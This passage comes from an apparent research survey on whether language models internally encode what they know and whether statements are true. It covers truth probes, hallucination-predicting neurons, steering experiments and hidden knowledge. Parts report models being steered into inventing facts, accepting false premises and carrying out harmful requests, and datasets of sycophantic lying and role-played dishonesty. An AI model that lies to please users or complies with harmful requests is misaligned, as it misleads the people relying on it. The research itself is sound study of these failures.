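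Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each direction they then calculated

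separation = (share of known entities where it is active) − (share of unknown entities where it is active).

A direction that was active for 95 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.90 (0.95 minus 0.05). The best directions worked for all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another, found by reversing the subtraction, was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

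These directions also affect what the model does. The team added a multiple of a direction, *d*, to the hidden state, *x*:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *αd*.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These interventions were strong, with the added numbers about twice as large as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in larger models.

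The signal acts on the recall mechanism that Geva and colleagues described. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the last token's attention to the subject, which weakened the model's ability to extract an attribute, while adding the "known" direction increased that attention.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in Gemma before its chat training, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. This may explain the difference between 82 and 33 per cent in the refusal experiment. Training could build on the signal for unassociated errors, which mostly concern unfamiliar people, but the signal is weak or absent for the familiar people involved in most associated errors.

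Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a measure of how internal activity is distributed in a family of Polish language models. The measure could show that a model had never encountered the invented name "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether the model was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. The paper concludes that the measure detects familiarity with a person or thing, not factual reliability.

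The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a case where the model, in Arabic, confidently said the Eiffel Tower was in Dubai. The recognition features still affected this false answer in the same way, so they seem to control whether the model retrieves what it has stored, true or false.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones among the questions a chat model chose to answer. The best direction they found in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this direction is active in sentences such as one reporting that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent information that is unknown or withheld. It is useful for predicting errors, but it is weak evidence that the model represents its own answer as false.

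### Neurons that predict errors

Other researchers have looked for signs of error in single neurons, the individual units inside a multi-layer perceptron. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, drew ten answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time, and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time without declining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer:

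contribution of neuron *j* = ‖*h<sub>j</sub>*‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where *h* is the perceptron's output, *h<sub>j</sub>* is the part that comes from neuron *j*, and the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers.

Next, Gao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict errors from these contributions. They used an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights and drives most of them to zero. They called the neurons that kept positive weights "H-neurons". These made up less than 0.1 per cent of all neurons in every model they tested.

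For comparison, the team trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On new trivia answers, half of them right and half wrong, the H-neuron classifiers were 70 to 84 per cent accurate in six models, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the random-neuron classifiers. The H-neuron classifiers also did better on a second set of general questions and on biomedical questions.

Results were less consistent for questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that does not exist. Predictions based on the H-neurons were 97 per cent accurate in Llama-3.3-70B but only 43 per cent accurate in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than chance. In Mistral-7B, even predictions based on randomly chosen neurons were 81 per cent accurate, which suggests that the information needed to predict errors can be spread across many neurons.

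To find out what the H-neurons do, the team multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Raising the activity generally made the models more compliant. They were more likely to accept the false premise of a question about the colour of a cat's feathers, follow a misleading text about Marie Curie, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, or carry out a harmful request. The trend had exceptions, including a small Gemma model that, as the factor rose, agreed with mistaken users more at first and then less.

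Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons promote a general tendency to comply with the user, rather than simply encoding factual errors. If so, H-neurons are like the thermometer's low-battery light. They predict errors because a model with a strong tendency to answer will do so even when it doesn't know the answer, but they don't represent whether the answer is true. The tendency seems to start before chat training, because classifiers trained on chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models.

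### Where the follow-up studies disagree

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether neurons that predict errors in one subject also predict them in others. They trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.78 on the task used for training and 0.56 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

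However, the tasks differ in much more than subject. Only one consists of open trivia questions. In others, the model has to classify the sentiment of financial news, judge whether an action is wrong, or decide whether computer code has a security flaw. A mistake about sentiment is not a failure to recall a fact, so the result does not show that each area of factual knowledge has its own error neurons.

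The answer format may also explain some of the results. Suppose a model says "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another. A classifier trained on the first could identify wrong answers by detecting "yes", and would then do worse than guessing on the second. Vaddi and Vaddi found several results far below 0.5, including an AUROC of 0.21 when they applied a classifier trained on code to moral judgements. They interpret these as signs of opposing mechanisms in the model, but a difference between tasks in how often it gives each answer could also produce them. Classifiers transferred best between the legal and science tests, which are both multiple-choice.

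*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the search in two models from the Gemma 3 family, using three sets of short factual questions. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on general questions that people had typed into a search engine. Every classifier also did better than chance on the two sets it had not been trained on, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.87.

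The two follow-up studies agree more than their titles suggest. A classifier trained on one set of factual questions can work on another, but it mostly fails on tasks that don't involve recalling facts. The high scores that Cavus and colleagues reported call for some caution because they counted refusals as incorrect answers, so their classifiers may have partly learned to detect refusals. Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from their training data.

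Cavus and colleagues raise a different objection to the original claim, that the selected neurons aren't special. Of the 22 H-neurons they examined in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected.

The L1 penalty explains how this can happen. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 from them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the classifier puts all the weight on one neuron or gives each a weight of 1, so it doesn't favour either solution. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it would spread the weight across both neurons. When the team switched to a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the most important.

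The selection also depended on the sample of questions. When the team repeated the search on resampled data, the overlap between lists averaged 0.45 to 0.69, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight neurons with five in common would score 0.45. No neuron appeared in the lists for all three question sets.

The studies differ most on whether H-neurons cause errors. Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Cavus and colleagues found a statistically significant effect, but not one that would help reduce errors. Switching off the H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so most of the drop may not be specific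 to H-neurons.

Cavus and colleagues treat this as evidence that H-neurons have a causal role. But if these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The small drop could instead mean that the neurons help the model answer questions in general. The team did not test whether the intervention also made the model worse at other tasks.

Gao and colleagues' main causal claim was about compliance, and neither follow-up study repeated the compliance tests. A neuron could make a model more willing to accept a false premise but have little effect on its answers to ordinary trivia questions, where the user expects an answer and the model nearly always gives one.

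## Whether models represent the truth of statements they read

The recall experiments concern answers that a model writes. Other researchers give a model finished statements to read, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and look for a signal of truth in its hidden states. Recalling a fact and recognising it are different abilities, since someone who can't remember the capital of Australia may still recognise "Canberra is the capital" as true.

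### The first probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a statement was true from a language model's hidden states. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained the network on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic. Its average accuracy was between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. When they showed one of the models five labelled statements and had it judge the next, it was right only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

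They expected to find a signal because detecting a false claim can help a model predict what comes next, as Ravfogel and colleagues later showed with artificial texts. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception.

Most of the researchers' labels came from reference tables. For example, they took hydrogen's atomic number, 1, from its row to make a true statement, and took a wrong number from another element's row to make a false one. For scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known ones and their opposites. Two people checked these statements, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one checker questioned.

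### A search without labels

A method that needs no labels could, in principle, find out what a model knows even where people are mistaken. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed one, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", to hide which word the text ends with. It then fits a linear probe that minimises the average over all questions of

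loss = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)²,

where *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the probe's scores for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

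Across five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2 per cent accurate on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test labels. The evaluation therefore used a little information from an observer.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the consistency condition does not single out knowledge. A probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If *p*<sup>+</sup> is 1 and *p*<sup>−</sup> is 0 when the question has that property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The loss is therefore zero, even though the probe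 has nothing to do with cats or mammals.

This proves that such probes exist, but not that the method finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have detected something simpler than her opinion, since a probe could succeed by detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

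The review's sentiment was still visible in the hidden states, but another feature was now more prominent, and the method picked out that one instead. Consistency alone was not enough to identify the sentiment. Russell raised a similar objection to the coherence theory of truth, that more than one set of beliefs can be coherent.

### How a probe can read the form of a sentence

Supervised probes did poorly on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. They were only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training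 data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first, *a*, is 1 if the city and country in a sentence belong together and −1 if they don't. The second, *n*, is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for one with "not". A probe trained only on ordinary sentences learns the weights (2, 0).

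| Sentence | *a* | *n* | Probe's score | Actually true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | 0.12 | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | 0.12 | Yes |

The probe makes no errors on the kind of sentences it was built for, but it gets every negated sentence wrong (AUROC 0). It detects whether the city and country go together, which is the same as detecting truth only when the sentence contains no "not".

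Training on all four sentences wouldn't help. A linear probe gives each sentence the score *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*n* plus a constant, then converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. If we add the scores within each pair, the two true sentences and the two false ones, *a* and *n* cancel out. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the true sentences can't both score higher than the false ones. A linear probe can work on all four only if the model has already computed a third number, *t* = *a* × *n*, which is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. If a linear probe succeeds on new sentences of both forms, that is therefore evidence that the model represents more than an association between cities and countries.

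Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that "close association" could be the rival feature, and found that training on statements together with their negations made probes generalise better. Their own method takes the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to the average hidden state of true ones:

*θ* = *μ*<sub>true</sub> − *μ*<sub>false</sub>.

In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier given only the words in the statements scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. But probes trained only on "larger than" did badly on "smaller than", scoring 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter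 model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

The likelihood of the text doesn't fully explain the results either. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about cities, the true ones tended to be less probable (a correlation of −0.63). Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements in datasets of this kind.

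Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the direction affects what the model does. They added it to the hidden states for false statements and had the model label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found using statements about cities and their negations moved the verdict 85 per cent of the way towards the verdict for true statements. Subtracting it from the hidden states for true statements moved the verdict 97 per cent of the way in the other direction. The direction for likely text also had a large effect, 70 per cent when added and 54 per cent when subtracted, so changing the model's verdict is not enough to show that a direction represents truth. The test statements were about Spanish words, where truth and probability almost coincide.

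Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the negation problem by proposing that the hidden states contain two directions. One, corresponding to *t* in the example, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other, corresponding to *a*, separates them correctly in ordinary sentences but the wrong way round in negated ones. In ordinary sentences *t* and *a* are equal, so the training data gives a probe no basis for choosing between them. If the probe gives them equal weight, they cancel out in negated sentences and the AUROC is 0.5. If it gives more weight to *a*, the AUROC falls to 0. *Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and a classifier based on this structure was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements.

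### Layers, instructions and harder statements

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probes in the middle layers correctly separated true from false here too.

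In layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models encode truth.

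Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations even in the last few layers. Training after pretraining may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes two-thirds of the way through the layers of two models that had only been pretrained, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Its measure, *d*′, is the gap between the average scores for true and false statements, divided by how much scores vary within each group. A negative value means false statements score higher on average. A probe trained on simple statements had a *d*′ of −1.28 on negated ones in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning on example responses, the values were +0.69 and +3.05.

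Even before fine-tuning, the hidden states contained enough information for other probes to separate true negated statements from false ones perfectly. Fine-tuning seems to have aligned simple and negated statements along one direction rather than adding information that was missing.

Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements. Some joined two facts with "and", some said how many cities in a list were in a given country, and others were sums with one, two or three operations. Truth became detectable early for single facts and pairs of facts, and much later for sums and counting. The AUROC was close to 1 for lists of two cities, where the model can check each city, and 0.82 for lists of five. Most of the drop came when a third city was added. A probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five.

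These results limit the claim that a single direction encodes truth for every kind of statement. They are weaker evidence about what the model does when it can work out the answer, because the study didn't test whether the model could count the cities or do the sums. If it can't, it has no correct answer to represent. The harder statements were also longer, and the probes could detect only linear differences at the last token.

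When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts also changed, and was nearly at right angles to the old one. With this prompt, probes trained on sums worked better on facts, and those trained on sums with two operations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements.

The word "Answer:" seems to matter more than the question, since the direction stayed close to the original when the team left "Answer:" out. This is probably because the last hidden state before an answer has to prepare the model's next word. A probe could therefore be detecting an upcoming "yes" or "no", which would be the same for a sum and a claim about Paris. That signal would still indicate how the model judges the statement, but it might be absent when the model only reads a statement.

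### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked how far a truth direction extends beyond facts about the world. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
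- ethical, where the model's reply says that an action someone describes is wrong or not wrong.

For the first four kinds, the user's prompt was "Please tell me a fact", and the researchers supplied the statement as the model's reply. The task was therefore closer to judging a given statement than to answering a question. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind, and also worked well on the other four.

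The probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first dataset tested sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

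With the labels reversed, a probe that detected truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected whether the reply suited the request should have an AUROC near 1. The second result, near 0.5, fits neither. The instruction to be dishonest evidently changed the hidden states in a way that made the probes fail.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that some directions are shared by every kind of truth while others are useful for only one, and that a probe trained on a single kind picks up a mixture of these directions.

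But a probe can succeed on every dataset without a shared feature. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for true empirical statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, and another number does the same for fictional statements. A probe that reads only the first number fails on fiction. A probe that adds the two works on both kinds, although no single number covers both. Ying and colleagues mention a similar possibility. Transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of something shared, but there was no such transfer to sycophantic lying.

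The joint probe is also hard to describe as a truth detector. To do well, it had to rank false statements above true ones on the dishonesty dataset and true statements above false ones for ordinary facts. It detects something closer to whether a reply is the expected kind than to whether it is correct.

### What the geometry and the steering add

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction, *w<sub>A</sub>*, with that of a probe trained on the test data, *w<sub>B</sub>*. Their measure was

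cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w<sub>A</sub>*, *w<sub>B</sub>*) = *w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*w<sub>B</sub>* / √[(*w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*w<sub>A</sub>*)(*w<sub>B</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*w<sub>B</sub>*)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves Σ out. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.80, which suggests that they nearly always disagree. The weighted version is 0.83, because the axis on which they agree is the one where the statements differ most.

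The weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets (*R*² = 0.98), against 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. This is a reason to doubt studies that treat a low ordinary cosine similarity as proof that two kinds of truth have separate representations. It is weaker evidence about what the directions represent, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If the second probe separates those statements almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow it will also separate them well, whatever the reason their scores agree.

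The team also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to the right answer with the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of the right-to-wrong ratio by 0.05 on average, an increase of about 5 per cent in the ratio. Steering along the general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, a decrease of about 7 per cent in the ratio.

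Both effects are small, and the comparison favours the specific directions because the test contained only factual questions, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Marks and Tegmark's interventions had much larger effects, but they changed whether the model labelled a statement in the prompt as true or false. A direction may strongly affect such labels but have very little effect when the model has to produce a name.

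### What a shared direction could be about

Peter Pan doesn't exist, so it is odd for a model to represent "Peter Pan can fly" like a fact about water. One explanation is that the direction represents truth, and the model processes the sentence as a claim about the story, as people often do without needing the words "in the book". On this reading, the sentence is true because of what J. M. Barrie wrote.

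The direction may instead represent what people accept. Nearly everyone who writes about Peter Pan says that he can fly, just as nearly everyone agrees on the boiling point of water and that lying to a jury is wrong. This explanation also covers the ethical statements without assuming that moral claims can be true.

The datasets were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. When Ying and colleagues had a language model write the empirical statements, they asked for widely known and uncontroversial facts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from being "commonly believed". Researchers need statements for which the two differ, such as the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. If a probe consistently classified popular myths as false, in a model that had learned the facts, acceptance would be a poor explanation of the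 results.

Arithmetic gives some evidence against the simplest version of the acceptance view. At layer 25, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, even when the model was not instructed to judge them. People have no commonly held opinion about most such sums. They would accept the right answer if they worked it out, but what people would accept after checking is very close to truth.

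The direction could instead represent how well a statement fits its context, as Paris fits with France and flying fits with Peter Pan. Simple association can't explain probes that also work on negated statements, but fit could also mean being a suitable reply. A false statement is a suitable reply when the model has been asked to play a dishonest person, just as a true one is when it has been asked for a fact. The failure on the dishonesty dataset shows that the direction doesn't simply follow this kind of suitability either.

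A direction might also reflect whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned or worked out. If so, we would expect the network trained on the wrong opening date for a bridge to place "The bridge opened in 1913" on the true side. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives some evidence of a link with knowledge. In small models, the more facts a model was unable to produce, the further a single truth direction fell behind a probe that used the whole hidden state.

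If the direction tracks whether a statement agrees with the model's stored information, that would explain why it is shared across subjects and why it can fail to match the facts. It could still represent truth, since a person's judgement that something is true also depends on what they have learned. Whether it does depends partly on how the rest of the model uses it.

### What depends on the labels

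Levinstein and Herrmann point out that when an observer mislabels statements, a supervised probe may do better by detecting something other than truth. Suppose a training set has 95 plain facts and falsehoods with correct labels, and 5 popular myths that the observer has labelled as true. A direction that follows the truth matches 95 of the labels, and a direction that follows popular belief matches all 100, so training favours popular belief. If someone removes the myths, both directions match every remaining label, and training no longer favours either one.

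Careful labelling doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers choose clear cases to get the labels right, and those are the cases on which truth, textbooks and public opinion agree. Even so, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann note is not clearly true.

Using labels to train a probe doesn't mean that observers create the difference it finds. The model produces its hidden states before the probe has any labels, and its weights stay the same throughout. If researchers assigned the labels at random, a probe might memorise them, but it would do no better than guessing on new statements. When a probe works on a topic it wasn't trained on, the hidden states must differ in some way that correlates with the labels on both topics.

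Some of these differences are visible even with methods that don't use truth labels. Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states along the directions in which they varied most, and in the larger Llama 2 models the true and false statements formed separate groups. But they had chosen statements that differed little except in whether they were true. In similar plots of the more varied datasets that Ying and colleagues used, true and false statements were mixed together. An observer can therefore influence the result by choosing the statements as well as by labelling them.

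A probe deserves less confidence on subjects where the people who label its training data are ignorant or mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues point out that accurate labels would be especially hard to obtain for systems with knowledge that people lack. Researchers could study a milder version of the problem by training a probe on labels from people who believe common myths, then comparing its scores with experts' labels. If the scores matched the experts' labels on myths absent from the training data, they would have to reflect something more than the original labellers' opinions.

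## How a model can hold the right answer and give a wrong one

The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, but a probe that read the model's hidden states scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

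If results like this hold up, a model can contain information that favours the right answer while giving a wrong one, and part of the difference between right and wrong answers is internal. Probes on statements written by people can't settle this, because the model doesn't choose an answer in those tests.

### A signal at the answer itself

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely. The answer is often part of a longer sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find the words that determine whether the reply is right, here "Hartford", and trained a linear probe on the answering model's hidden states at those words.

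For the chat version of Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer. The best score based on output probabilities was 0.75. The differences were smaller for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, where the figures were 0.81 at the last token, 0.83 at the answer and 0.79 from the output probabilities.

The probes transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews, and tested it on the other nine. Most probes did better than chance, but rarely better than the model's output probabilities. The scoring was also generous, because an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7, on the grounds that the probe had found a signal but its predictions were reversed. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models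 have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill.

They also drew 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe could identify questions to which a model would give more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90). It was much worse at identifying questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). These repeated errors are closely related to the self-consistent errors that methods based on agreement fail to detect.

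Finally, the team let the probe choose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, such as those the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. Those large gains are less impressive than they look, because the team had picked out these questions for how seldom the right answer came up, so the model's usual answer was bound to do badly on them.

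### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Gekhman and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. For each question they collect correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and some scoring method gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

*K* = (1 / |Ω|) Σ<sub>(*a*, *b*) ∈ Ω</sub> 1[*S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)].

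Here Ω is the set of pairs of a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *b* to the question *q*, *S* is the scoring method, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal ones can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

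For the Volvo question, the scores were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

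Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. Prompting the model to check each answer ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, so *K* is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its *K* is 1.

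A *K* of 1 means only that the probe puts the answers in the right order. Its highest score here is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would class all six answers as wrong.

*K* is in effect an AUROC within a single question, so it avoids a weakness of many earlier tests. A probe that only detects whether a question is about someone obscure will give every answer to that question much the same score, so detecting obscurity won't raise its *K*.

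The main study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The team sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had a language model label them. For every model and every type of question, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any of three external methods. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, as if the best external method had ranked half the pairs correctly and the probe 70 per cent. The gap ranged from 14 per cent in Llama 3 8B to 57 per cent in Gemma. In a smaller experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, it was 12.5 per cent.

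The best external method was always the prompt that asks the model to check an answer. So a model can still identify in its output, when asked, some of the answers it fails to produce. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but nobody can test them all, and a better prompt might narrow the gap further.

### Answers that a thousand samples miss

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer by hand and scored it with the others. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in any sample.

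The probe could not have memorised the facts from its training labels, because the team made sure that no subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions. It also does not simply favour answers the model finds likely. Its correct training examples were answers the model had given under greedy decoding, so it could have learned to score likelihood instead of correctness, but then it would have ranked an unsampled answer near the bottom.

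In practice, the probe helped only modestly. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly, averaged over the three models. Selecting the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3 per cent, and selecting with the probe gave 23.7. Perfect selection would have given 44.3 per cent, so the probe selected a wrong answer in nearly half of the cases where a right one was among the samples. When the reference answers were added to the samples, selecting with the probe gave 32.0 per cent.

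Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that much of this knowledge is inaccessible only when the question is asked in a particular way. They count a fact as encoded if a model can usually supply it when the prompt reproduces the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They count it as known only if the model can usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. A model may correctly complete a sentence saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

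By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The standard for knowing is strict, since one failure in four questions is enough to miss it. But a model with the same weights can give the right answer after one prompt and a wrong one after another, which is stronger evidence than a probe or label on hidden states that the information is available to the model's own computation.

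### Readable in the middle layers, absent from the output

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point at which a right answer loses out. The paper appeared in March, but they replaced its results in October because their code had applied a processing step to the final hidden states twice. In one Qwen model, the distorted states reproduced the model's top choice only 16 per cent of the time. The correction also removed a supposed split between two kinds of model. The figures here come from the October version.

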